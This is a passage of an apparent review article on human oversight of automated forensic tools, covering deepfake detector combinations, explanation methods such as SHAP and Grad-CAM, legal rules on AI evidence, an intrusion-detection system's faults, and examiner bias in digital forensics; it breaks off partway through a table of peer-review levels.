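The division helps less when one block does nearly all the processing. The group treats the inside of each block as a black box, so a reviewer sees only its input and output. If a neural network takes in a whole face and returns a score, the reviewer has no intermediate results to check. The 2022 paper also tests the model on detectors rather than reviewers, so it doesn't report what share of errors reviewers catch. The model also has no official standing. Krätzer (2024), in *Domain-Specific Forensic Process Models for Media Forensics*, says that an academic work cannot set guidelines for a forensic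 field, and that an authority such as the BSI would have to set them.

### Five detectors and two ways to combine them

Researchers often recommend combining several detectors, since a forger who knows how one works may hide the traces it detects. Kraetzer and colleagues used their model to describe such a combination. They took three of their existing detectors, which examined the eyes, the mouth and the foreground, and added two based on blinking. One used the eye aspect ratio, and the other used a neural network to estimate the probability of a blink in each frame.

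They measured performance with kappa, which corrects for lucky guesses:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement here is between the detector's answers and the truth. A kappa of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. If half the videos are deepfakes, a detector that is right 70% of the time has a kappa of (0.7 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.4. Correcting for guessing matters because many test collections are lopsided. One of the group's test sets had 5,049 deepfakes and only 300 genuine videos. A program that called every video in it a deepfake would be right 94% of the time and have a kappa of 0.

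| Detector | Kappa in preparation | Weight in the combination |
|---|---|---|
| Mouth | 0.89 | 0.372 |
| Foreground | 0.42 | 0.176 |
| Eyes | 0.38 | 0.159 |
| Blinking, eye aspect ratio | 0.37 | 0.155 |
| Blinking, neural network | 0.33 | 0.138 |

The group combined the detectors by majority vote, which counts each detector equally, and by a weighted combination, in which a detector's influence is proportional to its kappa. It tested both methods on 120 genuine videos and 120 deepfakes. Because the two classes are the same size, kappa converts directly into a number of correct answers.

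| Method | Three old detectors | All five detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | κ = 0.725 (207 of 240 correct) | κ = 0.542 (185 correct) |
| Weighted combination | κ = 0.808 (217 correct) | κ = 0.783 (214 correct) |

Adding two detectors that had each done better than chance therefore made both combinations worse. The majority vote probably got much worse because three of the five detectors now analyzed the eyes, and together they could outvote the mouth detector, which was by far the best. The weights gave some protection because, if each detector votes yes or no and the threshold is 0.5, the other four must all agree to overrule the mouth detector.

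The smaller fall of 0.025 is three videos out of 240 and could easily be chance. But the researchers found the best threshold for the weighted combination by trying different values. If they did this on the test videos, 0.783 overstates its performance.

Kraetzer and colleagues describe the two new detectors as reaching a kappa of about 0.4, but the actual values were 0.37 and 0.33. Both are below the 0.4 they propose as a minimum for research, and far below the 0.95 they suggest for casework. They deliberately broke their own rule to see what would happen. On the unbalanced test set of new videos, the detectors scored 0.02 and 0.04, which is practically guessing. The deepfakes in that set reproduced natural blinking so well that the curve for a fake was almost identical to the curve for its source. On an older collection with cruder fakes, the same detectors had scored 0.55 and 0.43.

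The separate tests could not show how much harm the weak detectors would do when combined with the others. A weak detector can improve a combination if it makes different mistakes from the others and has a suitable weight. Here, including the same two detectors reduced the number of correct answers by 22 under one rule and by three under the other. Individual kappas also don't show that three detectors depend on the same small part of the face and will tend to fail together.

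A reviewer who checked this analysis block by block could have found that every block worked as documented. The rule that combines the scores is also a step and needs its own test on material with known answers. The report should not present agreement among five detectors as five independent findings, just as it should not count two examiners who relied on the same score as two independent opinions.

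### Why the examiner should decide

In the group's design, the detector outputs its measurements and a score. The examiner considers them together with other traces, such as the file's metadata, its known history and the camera's noise pattern, weighs other possible explanations, and decides. Siegel, Kraetzer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Media Forensic Considerations of the Usage of Artificial Intelligence* that deepfake detection should work this way whenever the result may go to court.

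One reason to keep the decision with the examiner is accountability. A court can question an examiner, but not a classifier, about the method and anything that may have influenced the result, and can hold the examiner responsible for the answer.

Error rates give another, less obvious reason to keep the decision with the examiner. Courts want to know how often a method is wrong, but the blink detectors show that a rate measured on one collection of videos can be far off for another. Somebody has to judge whether the measured rate applies to the video in this case, and a detector generally gives no sign when a forgery is of a kind it wasn't trained on.

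Judging context also requires a person. A health campaign against malaria used deepfake techniques to let David Beckham address viewers in nine languages. A detector could correctly flag that video as a deepfake, but a court could not determine from that result whether anyone meant to deceive.

Finally, a person accused on the basis of a video, or whose own video the police dismiss as fake, should be able to contest the finding. They need written reasoning to do this, because a score of 0.97 alone gives them no argument to challenge.

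Siegel and colleagues acknowledge that the examiner is also a new source of error. Confirmation bias may lead an examiner to read an ambiguous score as support for an earlier suspicion, and an examiner who does not understand the score may misread it. An examiner may also overrule a detector that was right, and the earlier research on practitioners who disregarded statistical output suggests this is a real danger. The opposite risk is automation bias, where the examiner accepts the detector's output without independent judgment.

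The objections to leaving the decision with the examiner weaken some of the reasons for it more than others. Accountability and the right to contest a finding would favour a human decision even if detectors were somewhat more accurate than examiners. The argument from error depends on who makes fewer mistakes, so it could favour the detectors as they improve.

The design also doesn't specify whether the examiner records an opinion before seeing the score (Level 2 on the six-level scale of algorithm involvement) or afterwards (Level 3). A laboratory could address much of the objection that examiners may wrongly override the score by requiring a written reason whenever they disagree with it and having a colleague review those cases.

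Siegel and colleagues expect trained image analysts to be the most likely to notice when a detector behaves strangely. They want laboratories to collect the analysts' feedback and to train examiners in handling misclassifications. Their expectation is plausible, but it depends on what the examiner can see of the detector's workings.

### What a decision tree and a heat map reveal

The group discusses two displays. The first is for classifiers that use a single decision tree, unlike the bullet-matching program, which uses hundreds. In earlier work, the group built an interface that shows the examiner every feature the tree considered and how each influenced the result. A reviewer can follow the tree's questions and compare the answers with the video to find wrong measurements, questions that make no sense, and values that fell just to one side of a cut-off.

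The display cannot show that the tree's questions are out of date. If the person in a newer deepfake blinks normally, a tree built on blinking would label the video "not manipulated". Every number and step displayed would be correct, but the video would still be fake. A tree that draws on 120 features may also be too large to follow. The display is of little use for deep neural networks, whose features are far more numerous and abstract.

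For those, the usual display is a saliency map, which colours the parts of the picture that most influenced the result. Siegel and colleagues consider Grad-CAM among the more suitable methods, partly because the BSI recommends it. Grad-CAM measures how strongly the score responds to each pattern that a late layer of the network detects, and shows where in the picture those patterns occur.

The map is a good way to check whether a detector relied on a sensible region. If a detector for manipulated mouths responds mainly to a television channel's logo, something is wrong, regardless of its score. Maps might also have revealed a problem like the one in the five-detector example, if three networks with different names had all responded to the eyes. Kraetzer and colleagues suspect that such overlaps are common among neural detectors and that practitioners mostly miss them.

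But a map only shows which parts of the image influenced the detector, not why they did. A bright patch over the eyes could mean a false reflection in the pupil, a pair of glasses or heavy compression. An examiner who expects a fake will easily settle on the first explanation. Some maps are also unstable. Siegel and colleagues report that LIME, a method that scores whole patches of the image, may give results that cannot be reproduced with its default settings. A reviewer therefore needs the settings as well as the map, and should generate the map again.

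A detector is most misleading when it responds to a harmless difference between the real and fake examples in its training data. Kraetzer and Hildebrandt describe a test for this in *Explainability and Interpretability for Media Forensic Methods*, using an older program that searches photographs for hidden messages. They hid messages in photographs and then compressed the files in a way that destroyed the messages. If a classifier can still separate these photographs from ordinary ones, it must be responding to traces of the compression. These traces cover the whole picture, so a saliency map would probably look unremarkable.

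Siegel and colleagues propose a questionnaire in which users rate how good a display is. It adds five questions to the ten in the existing System Causability Scale. They also cite the opposing view that such ratings are unreliable because people may approve of explanations that confirm what they already think. That objection seems right. A better test would give examiners displays from detectors with known faults and count how many of those faults they find.

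### Six public tools and an investigator's eye

*How Effective Are Publicly Accessible Deepfake Detection Tools?* (Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how a trained person compares with the tools. Two professional investigators with law enforcement experience tested six free tools on 250 images, in two experiments with separate sets of images.

In one, the investigators used three forensic tools on 100 images. The tools produce maps of noise, compression and repeated areas but give no verdict, so the investigator has to decide what the maps mean. In the other, they ran 150 images through three AI classifiers, which return a label and a confidence score. An investigator had already judged each of these images by eye, with no aid except zooming in.

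| Method | Images | Fakes detected | Genuine images cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forensically, read by an investigator | 100 | 83% | 70% |
| FotoForensics, read by an investigator | 100 | 84% | 57% |
| InVID & WeVerify, read by an investigator | 100 | 87% | 38% |
| FaceOnLive | 150 | 70% | 92% |
| Bitmind | 150 | 52% | 92% |
| DecopyAI | 150 | 48% | 93% |
| Investigator's eye alone | 150 | 94% | 93% |

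The figures for the forensic tools illustrate the objection about misreading. With InVID & WeVerify, the investigators wrongly declared 23 of 37 genuine images to be manipulated. In one of these photographs, a brightly coloured object against a contrasting background caused several of the tool's methods to mark overlapping regions, which looked like corroboration. Some of the genuine images had undergone ordinary editing, which also leaves traces. However, nobody judged these 100 images by eye alone, so the experiment cannot show whether the maps misled the investigators or the images were simply hard to judge.

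The classifiers made the opposite mistake and passed many fakes as real. All three missed all ten images from HeyGen, a commercial service that makes talking avatars. DecopyAI caught all ten images from one generator but only one of ten from another. Confidence scores were sometimes high even for wrong answers. The exact rates mean little with only ten images per generator, but the three tools clearly shared a weakness in detecting HeyGen images.

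The investigator, judging by eye, did better than any of the tools, classifying 141 of 150 images correctly. The published percentages also allow a rough check on the concern that people overrule correct results. The investigator and FaceOnLive, the best classifier, disagreed on about 35 images. The investigator was right on 29 of them and the tool on six. An investigator who always deferred to the tool would have classified 118 images correctly instead of 141.

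The tool could still have been useful for flagging images to re-examine. The investigator made nine errors, and each of the three classifiers gave the right answer on six of them. Re-examining every image on which the investigator and FaceOnLive disagreed would have meant reviewing 35 images to find six errors, which is a reasonable amount of work in a serious case. This check would have missed the other three errors because the tool made them too. Rettinger and colleagues regard agreement between the two as a strong signal because it was correct 97% of the time, but the investigator alone was correct 94% of the time, so agreement adds less than the 97% figure suggests.

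The human result probably comes from one person, who knew it was a test in which many of the images would be fake. It also depends on faults that people can see, such as the irises of different colours, teeth without gaps between them and guns with missing parts that the investigator noticed. Such faults will presumably become rarer as generators improve, which will make visual inspection by an examiner less useful.

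Free online tools also make review difficult because their owners can update them at any time. A colleague who repeats the analysis a few months later may get a different score from the same image, and neither examiner will know whether the first result was a mistake. Rettinger and colleagues advise practitioners to treat each result as valid for its date, and to state in the report which tools they used, the known limitations and how human judgement entered the conclusion.

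Few practitioners seem to have such rules. *Ctrl+Alt+Deceit* (MacDermott, 2026) surveyed 59 people who work in or around digital forensics, 46 of them in the United Kingdom. Ninety per cent saw deepfakes as a growing problem, but 71% said their employer had issued no guidance on them, and only 22% felt confident that they could detect one. Deepfakes and other manipulated media were still fairly uncommon at work. Sixteen respondents had never encountered any there, and nine almost never had.

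The paper's subtitle refers to policing, but only 13 of the 59 respondents worked in law enforcement or government, and the largest group was academics. The respondents also volunteered, through conferences, social media and colleagues, so the percentages don't describe police forces in general. Nor does low confidence necessarily mean low accuracy. Still, it is demanding to rely on examiners to catch the detector's mistakes when most of them don't trust themselves to spot a fake and have no written procedure to follow.

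### Language models as auditors and judge

Software could also decide how much weight to give each detector. In *Dissecting Agentic Forensics*, Li, Bongini and colleagues (2026) built such a system using language models that can also read images. Seven specialised detectors examine a picture. Some look for wholly generated images, others for altered faces, and others for local edits such as an object pasted in from another photograph.

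A separate language model then audits each detector. It receives the picture, the detector's output and a short card that explains the detector's purpose and how to read its score. It keeps or discards the output and writes a brief justification. For example, it should discard a face detector's score if the picture contains no face. A final model, the judge, receives the picture, the remaining outputs and the auditors' justifications. It decides whether the picture is authentic and names the detector on which it based the decision.

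Li and colleagues compared six versions on 100 authentic and 100 manipulated pictures from sources absent from the detectors' training data. Because there were 100 of each, the numbers below are also percentages.

| Version | Manipulated pictures flagged | Flagged on the basis of a suitable detector | Authentic pictures cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule, no language model | 100 | 61 | 7 |
| One Gemma model audits and judges | 96 | 70 | 37 |
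| Gemma auditors and judge | 98 | 77 | 39 |
| The same, with guidance for the judge | 95 | 74 | 47 |
| GPT-4o auditors and judge, with guidance | 99 | 63 | 28 |
| Gemma auditors, GPT-5 judge, with guidance | 86 | 72 | 82 |

The fixed rule did badly because it labeled a picture fake if even one detector scored above the threshold. If seven detectors each independently cleared 70% of authentic pictures, all seven would clear only 0.7⁷, or about 8%, of them. Adding detectors without a good way to combine their results can therefore produce a system that labels nearly everything fake.

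Deciding which detector to believe clearly helped, and most of the improvement came from using a stronger judge. The auditors seem to have contributed less. Li and colleagues credit them with about ten points by comparing the single Gemma model with the full Gemma version, but the full version also added the guidance telling the judge to look for conflicts and false alarms. Adding only the auditors raised the number of authentic pictures cleared from 37 to 39. The auditors and the judge were all copies of one model, so they may have shared blind spots. The auditors did help the judge credit a suitable detector more often.

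The middle column matters to anyone reviewing the result. The version with the GPT-5 judge correctly flagged 86 manipulated pictures, but for 14 of them its reasoning was wrong because it relied on a detector that was not designed for that kind of manipulation. A reviewer who checked only the verdict would pass all 86, and an opposing expert could then discredit the reasoning in court.

Clearing 82 of every 100 authentic pictures is also not enough for searching large collections. If one picture in 100 is manipulated, fewer than 5% of the pictures this version flags would be manipulated.

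Unlike the Magdeburg design, the system decides without a person, and the experiment did not compare it with a person. If an examiner were put in charge of it, they would receive a verdict and a fluent argument for it, which may be harder to resist than a number. A laboratory that wants to keep the decision with the examiner might do better to use only the auditors, to warn when a detector is working outside its range, and to show their comments after the examiner has recorded a first opinion.

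### Human oversight in European and American law

An early draft of the EU's AI Act treated deepfake detection as a high-risk use in its own right. Siegel and colleagues, writing shortly before the Act's adoption, explain that later drafts dropped this category but still covered detection in law enforcement and biometric identification. The final Act's high-risk uses include systems that help police evaluate the reliability of evidence. This would probably cover a detector that a police laboratory uses to authenticate a video.

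For such systems, Article 14 requires the provider to make human oversight possible in practice. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The start date for these duties, like that of the two-person rule for biometric identification, has been postponed to 2 December 2027.

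This comes close to the Magdeburg design, since the examiner must be free to reject the score. But the Act doesn't require the examiner to form an opinion before seeing the score, and the two-person rule in Article 14(5) doesn't cover deepfake detection. One overseer who looks at the score first and agrees with it would normally satisfy the Act.

In the United States, the main control is over what reaches the jury. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence allows an expert to testify if the testimony rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods that the expert has applied reliably to the case. In its 1993 Daubert decision, the Supreme Court suggested that judges ask whether a method is testable, whether a journal has peer-reviewed and published it, what its error rate is, whether standards govern its use, and whether scientists generally accept it. Kraetzer and colleagues think that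 few methods in media forensics meet these criteria. One that did, in United States v. Railey, links a photograph to a particular camera through the noise pattern of the camera's sensor. An FBI expert presented it.

Rule 702 applies to witnesses, so it doesn't cover a program's output offered with no expert to explain it. Proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's reliability conditions to such output, with an exception for simple scientific instruments. It would govern a detector's score, but not the question of whether a disputed video is genuine. It wouldn't require anyone to check the score before trial, though a party with no record of testing and review would find the reliability conditions hard to meet.

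The federal judiciary published proposed Rule of Evidence 707 for comment in August 2025, and the comment period ended in February 2026. The rule still needs the approval of the Judicial Conference and the Supreme Court, and Congress then has time to block it. On the ordinary timetable, it could not take effect before December 2027, if the judiciary adopts it at all.

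## Network intrusion: finding model faults through explanation plots

When somebody breaks into a computer network, much of the evidence consists of connection records called flows. Each flow lists the addresses and ports (numbered entry points) at both ends of one connection, its duration, and the number of packets and bytes sent each way. An investigator may have millions of flows and, unlike a bullet scan or a video, they can't be judged by eye. The reviewer therefore examines the model mainly through an explanation plot, usually a bar chart of how much each feature raised or lowered the score.

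Vela and Pellicer (2026), in *Network Intrusion Forensic Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describe a system called MODEXRE that classifies network flows and attaches an explanation plot to each prediction. They also report four faults they found while building it. They judged the repairs themselves, and they had not yet had lawyers evaluate the system or used it in a court case.

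### Two modes and a frozen model

The classifier is XGBoost, which builds a series of decision trees, each correcting errors left by the ones before it. Vela and Pellicer trained it on three public collections of network traffic (CICIDS2017, UNSW-NB15 and Kitsune) and on artificial records generated to resemble real ones.

They report most results as F1-macro. F1 combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of events the classifier puts in a category that belong there, and recall is the share of that category's events that the classifier finds. F1-macro weights every category equally, so rare attacks count as much as common ones. A perfect classifier scores 1.

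In Laboratory mode, the developers train, tune and certify models. Certification freezes a model and records its hash. In Formal mode, the system can apply the frozen model to case evidence but cannot retrain it. A log stores the hashes of each operation's input and output and links each entry to the previous one, so a later change to any entry breaks the chain. The entries carry no digital signatures, so the log can reveal tampering but cannot prove who did it.

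A reviewer can compare hashes to confirm that the model used in the case is the one the laboratory certified. A match doesn't show that the model works well, because a badly trained model also has a valid hash.

### How Shapley values divide up a score

The charts show Shapley values, which come from a game theory method for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the features and the winnings are the model's score. If the features are revealed to the model one at a time, a feature's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that feature is revealed, taken over every possible order. The average is needed because the change depends on which features the model already has.

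Suppose a model outputs 0.10 with neither of two features, 0.50 with only A, 0.20 with only B, and 0.90 with both. A raises the output by 0.40 if it comes first and by 0.70 if it comes after B, so its credit is the average, 0.55. B raises the output by 0.10 if it comes first and by 0.40 if it comes after A, so its credit is 0.25. The two credits add up to 0.80, the total rise from 0.10 to 0.90.

For any number of features, the credit of feature i is:

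φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here d is the number of features, S is a set of features that doesn't include i, and v(S) is the score when the model has only the features in S. The sum runs over every such set. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. With two features, this fraction is 1/2 for each of the two sets.

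In the example, A alone adds 0.40 and B alone adds 0.10. Another 0.30 is added only when both are present, and the method splits it equally between them. The chart shows only the resulting bars of 0.55 and 0.25, so a reader cannot tell that 0.30 of the score came from the combination.

Calculating v(S) also involves choosing how to fill in missing features, because most models cannot run without them. The software substitutes values, often from other records, and averages the results. The same flow can get different bars depending on the records used, since a two-hour connection stands out against ordinary web browsing but not against nightly backups. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of Shapley values that differ in this choice. A reviewer needs to know which version and which comparison data produced the chart.

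Vela and Pellicer used SHAP, the standard software for Shapley values. It can calculate them exactly for models made of decision trees.

### Three faults in the data and features

The first fault was a leak in the Kitsune data. A model that used only ports, addresses and time stamps reached an F1-macro of 0.984, which was suspiciously high for so little information. SHAP showed that the time stamp had the most weight. Kitsune combines recordings from separate sessions, one for each type of attack, so the model had learned to identify an event's session from its time stamp. Without the time stamp, the F1-macro fell to 0.662. Vela and Pellicer added an automated test that fails if anyone puts the time stamp back.

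The second fault appeared when the researchers tested their best model on a real alert. The model used 78 features and had an F1-macro of 0.9992, but an alert from Suricata, a common intrusion-detection program, reliably supplied only four of them. The system filled in the rest with zeros and classified a real password-guessing attack as normal traffic. A replacement with five features had a slightly lower F1-macro of 0.9655, but correctly classified the same alert as malicious, with a probability of 0.74. SHAP helped only afterwards, by showing that the replacement had relied mainly on incoming bytes and duration.

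The developers found the third fault when two models disagreed about a real alert. The general model classified it as malicious, while a specialised detector gave 99.99% confidence that it was not a port scan, in which an attacker tries many ports to find a way in. The specialised detector was probably right, since the alert described one flow of 500 packets and a scan consists of many short connections. The disagreement made the developers realise that the system analysed each flow separately and so could not detect port scans.

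They added three counts for the preceding 60 seconds: the ports the same source had contacted, the computers it had contacted, and the events it had produced. When one source tried eight ports, the port count rose from 1 at the first event to 8 at the last. The first event of a scan will therefore still look harmless, so a reviewer has to read the events as a sequence.

With these counts, the F1-macro for Kitsune's seven categories rose from 0.394 to 0.932. Some of that gain may come from a recurrence of the first fault, because the counts might also identify the session. Each recording contains one type of attack and probably has its own typical amount of traffic. Testing the model on recordings not used in training would settle this, but the developers split the events at random.

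### A real capture labelled entirely malicious

The last and most serious fault appeared when Vela and Pellicer recorded about 16 seconds of traffic from their own computer and ran it through the system. The system labelled all 111 events malicious, 84 as password guessing and 27 as port scans. They noticed the error because they inspected the traffic by hand and found ordinary, complete web connections.

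They then used SHAP to look for causes and reported three. One was the new count of events, which didn't account for how long the system had been watching, so a computer that was briefly busy looked like one making a sustained attack. To correct this, they gave the model the number of events per second as an extra feature. Another cause was the list of categories, which had merged reconnaissance (looking around a network for targets) with port scanning.

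The third cause, which they consider the most important, was in training. The data had one column that said whether an event was an attack and another that named the type. The certification program always trained only on the first, so it produced a binary classifier even when the developers wanted one that could name attacks. Their earlier paper, *Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026), deliberately used a binary classifier, so the later program may have inherited it.

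The validation results did not reveal the mistake because they measured performance on the same easy task. One faulty model, version 2, had an F1-macro of 0.9932 and an accuracy of 99.7%. Version 3, certified 44 minutes later with the same data and features, classified the data into 18 categories and had an F1-macro of 0.6214. In the file describing version 2, the field for category names was empty. A technical reviewer who compared that file with the categories in the report could have found the fault without running any code.

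On the original capture, version 3 labelled about 97 of the 111 events (87%) as normal. It also identified one computer as carrying out reconnaissance, with a mean probability of 0.97.

The repair seems real, but the explanation of the fault has gaps. A binary classifier can still answer "normal", so binary training doesn't explain why the model flagged harmless traffic as malicious. The event count explains that better. A binary classifier also couldn't have produced separate labels for password guessing and port scans. Those labels fit the project's earlier four-category model, yet Vela and Pellicer maintain that no model had learned to distinguish attacks. Version 2 already had the rate per second, so running it on the capture would have helped separate the causes, but they report no such result.

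The correct answers for the capture are also uncertain. If one computer was scanning the network, some of the original 111 alarms were justified, and the first manual inspection missed the scan. A second examiner who did not know the model's labels should have classified the events before anyone used them to judge the repair.

| Fault | How it came to light | What SHAP contributed |
|---|---|---|
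| Time stamp gave away the recording session | A result too good for so few features | Exposed the fault |
| Real alerts supplied 4 of 78 features | A real attack was labelled normal | Showed what the replacement model relied on |
| Each flow judged alone | Two models disagreed on a real alert | Showed the new counts influencing later predictions |
| Raw event count and binary training | Every event in a real capture was labelled malicious | Helped trace the causes |

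Explanation plots exposed one of the four faults, the one involving the time stamp, and the developers looked at the plot because they already distrusted the result. Real evidence exposed the other three faults.

### What an explanation plot cannot show

A long bar means that a feature influenced the score, not that the feature is a real trace of an attack. Vela and Pellicer could see from the plot that the time stamp mattered, but they needed to know how Kitsune was assembled to see that this was a fault. In *PROVEX* (2025), another explanation tool for intrusion detection, the model flagged unusual but harmless system maintenance. The explanation supported this false alarm because it correctly showed why the model had flagged the activity.

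With images, a highlighted region may not reflect what the model learned. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained models to distinguish cats from dogs. In one set of training pictures, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a watermark, so a model could use it as a shortcut. In a second set, half of the dogs and half of the cats had it, and in a third, none did. Five explanation methods, including one based on Shapley values, highlighted the watermark in test pictures whichever set the model was trained on. Their results resembled those of a simple filter that detects edges without using the model. The saliency maps used for deepfakes may have the same problem.

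A plot also cannot establish that the training data were sound, because a plot for one item can only point to things present in that item. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), researchers created a shortcut by adding an artificial patch to training pictures. When the model misclassified a test picture that had no patch, a saliency map could not reveal the cause. The researchers found it by tracing which training pictures had most influenced the answer, and these were pictures of sheep with the patch. Ordinary test scores may miss such shortcuts too, because the test data often contain the same misleading patterns as the training data, according to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026).

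The explanation may also be unstable. Siegel and colleagues noted this problem in LIME, a common alternative to SHAP, under its default settings. LIME makes many randomly altered copies of an item, records the model's score for each, and fits a simple formula to the scores near the original. The formula's weights are the explanation. *OptiLIME* (2020) traces most of the instability to the random choice of copies.

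*Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) tested LIME explanations on network traffic, using three types of model and four datasets. Standard LIME gave the same top features every time in only six of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. LIME randomly changes copies of the data, which can create impossible traffic, such as a flow with settings that its protocol doesn't have. When the researchers changed the sampling and corrected the impossible copies, the average overlap between repeated lists of top features in those six combinations fell from 1 to 0.575.

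A laboratory can make LIME repeatable by fixing the random seed, the number that determines which copies it makes. But this only hides the instability, so a reviewer should run LIME with several seeds. The SHAP explanations in the same study repeated exactly, which is useful for a case file but doesn't make them right. On one collection, LIME and SHAP ranked the features of the same neural network so differently that the correlation between the rankings was slightly negative (−0.137). In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) argue that the usual SHAP scores can mislead people who rely on them, and propose a different definition.

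### Whether explanations help people catch wrong outputs

Vela and Pellicer knew their system well and were looking for faults, but most users of an explanation are in a weaker position. The closest evidence on these users comes from a study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, in which 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, made 3,735 case reviews. They saw a model's score with or without a chart of Shapley values. None of the eight versions improved their performance, but the charts made them more confident. Greater confidence without better accuracy makes automation bias more likely in a reviewer.

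Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found the same pattern in a small study of 27 people solving visual puzzles. Participants got 37.0% right on their own and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer. Adding an explanation, either a heat map or a written one, left accuracy at 48.8% but raised their confidence.

Written explanations did help with logic questions from a law school admission test. In that study, 80 people each answered ten questions, and the AI was wrong on four. When the AI was wrong, people who saw only its answer rejected it and found the right one 27.5% of the time. Those who also saw an explanation from a language model did so 47.5% of the time. If we treat this as the catch rate c from the earlier formula, the explanation raised c by 20 percentage points, but people still failed to correct more than half of the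 errors.

The difference may be that a reader can check a written argument for mistakes. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, but people relied less on incorrect answers when the explanation contradicted itself. In a fact-checking experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who saw explanations that pointed to specific evidence did not follow wrong advice more often than people who saw no explanation.

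A reviewer cannot check a chart of Shapley values for contradictions in its reasoning, because it contains no argument. If the chart attributes an alarm to duration and incoming bytes, the reviewer has to open the recorded traffic and find out what the connection was for. Vela and Pellicer did this with their 111 events and learned that the labels were wrong from the web connections in the capture rather than from a chart.

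## Digital devices: how deeply examiners check one another's work

Unlike Vela and Pellicer, examiners who review a colleague's work on a seized phone or computer seldom go back to the data, even though two examiners with the same data may report quite different findings.

In 2021 Nina Sunde of the Norwegian Police University College and Itiel Dror, who had tested fingerprint examiners with shuffled candidate lists, published an experiment with digital forensic examiners. Sunde said in Forensic Focus' *Researcher Nina Sunde on Reducing Bias in Digital Forensic Analysis* that 65 examiners agreed to take part and 53 finished. They came from eight countries, mainly Norway, and had four to five hours to analyse a 3-gigabyte file and write a report, according to The Justice Gap's *Digital forensic evidence relied upon in court*. The file held the usual contents of a work computer, such as documents,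 emails and chats, and the case concerned a leak of confidential information. The examiners had to work alone, according to Bastian's *New Study Reveals Digital Forensic Examiners Inclined to Biasability*.

Everyone received the same file and scenario, but the background information differed. One group learned that the suspect had confessed. Another learned that she had sided with the workers in a wage dispute, which gave her a possible motive. A third group learned that the police believed somebody had framed her, as Berney-Edwards explains in a note for expert witnesses. The control group received no background information beyond the scenario.

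Sunde and Dror chose 11 traces in the file that were relevant to the case and counted how many each examiner reported. Finding them required only basic skills, but nobody found all 11. Forensic Magazine's *Study Suggests Digital Forensic Experts are Prone to Bias* reports that 66% of the examiners found between five and eight, and 26% found four or fewer. The other 8%, or four people, found nine or ten.

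The group that thought the suspect might be innocent found the fewest traces, and the group that knew of the wage dispute found the most. The examiners who knew of a confession did about as well as the control group.

### Inconsistency and bias need different remedies

The experiment measured two problems, inconsistency and bias. Inconsistency is disagreement between examiners who have the same information. Bias, in this experiment, is a shift in a group's overall findings when its background information changes.

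Sunde and Dror measured inconsistency by comparing examiners within each group. On the coefficient they used, 0.80 or more counts as strong agreement and less than 0.667 as inadequate. The confession group had the highest score for reporting the same traces, 0.51, and the group that heard of a possible frame-up scored 0.44. Examiners also agreed poorly on what the traces meant and what to conclude from them. Members of each group had the same background information, so hiding it would not have removed these disagreements.

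Examiners' reports could also agree with one another and all be incomplete, for example if every examiner who heard that the suspect was innocent stopped searching early and missed the same email.

A second examiner helps mainly with inconsistency. Suppose each examiner has a 55% chance of finding any given trace, and so finds about six of the 11 on average. Two examiners searching independently would together find about 80% (1 − 0.45²), or nearly nine. The real gain would be smaller because both will tend to miss the harder traces. If both have read that the suspect was probably framed, they may both search less thoroughly, and the second search will then recover less of what the first missed.

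All 11 traces were in the file, so the examiners who were "biased to find more" did the better search. A confession may make a thorough search seem unnecessary, while an unresolved suspicion may encourage one, but the experiment did not test this explanation. The 53 examiners were split into four groups of about 13, so the differences between groups depend on few people. More generally, an examiner's belief about the case may affect when the search stops, and a report doesn't normally show what a longer search would have found.

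*Digital Investigation Techniques* (Lyle, Guttman and colleagues, 2022), a draft review for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, points out that there are often several ways to search a device, so two examiners may find different information and both be correct. This is a fair defence of what each examiner reports, but it does not excuse an omission that matters to the case, and the experiment counted omissions.

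Hiding a case's background from examiners is also harder than in fingerprint work. A fingerprint examiner can compare two prints without knowing the crime, but someone who opens a 3-gigabyte file has to know what to look for, and the file is full of information about its owner. Sunde told Forensic Focus that laboratories would probably have to decide case by case which information an examiner doesn't need. She prefers that examiners write down competing hypotheses, including one that favours the suspect, and record how each finding bears on them. Many participants said they had worked from hypotheses, but the vast majority had not written them down. Since the results still showed bias, she suspects that thinking about alternatives does little to prevent it. A reviewer could at least check hypotheses that were written down.

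### The seven levels of the Peer Review Hierarchy

Horsman and Sunde (2020) write in *The need for peer review in digital forensics* that peer review is often the main check on digital casework and sometimes the only one. They proposed the Peer Review Hierarchy, which has seven levels of review, each taking more work than the one below it. The table lists the levels as Bauge, Ryser and colleagues describe them in *Evaluating the scope of peer review in digital Forensics*, with the errors each level can miss.

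| Level | What the reviewer inspects | What can escape the review |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Administrative check | Whether the examiner did the requested tasks on the right items | Any error in how the examiner did them |
| 2: Proof check | Spelling and grammar | A wrong finding in correct prose |
| 3: Sense review | Whether the report is clear and coherent | A wrong finding, clearly explained |
| 4: Conceptual review | Whether the methods and reasoning in the report support its conclusions | Software faults and misread data that the report repeats, and overlooked evidence |
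| 5: Sampled verification review | Some of the findings, checked in the data with a different tool or method | Errors in the other findings, and overlooked evidence |
| 6: Full verification review | All the reported findings, checked in the same way | Overlooked evidence |
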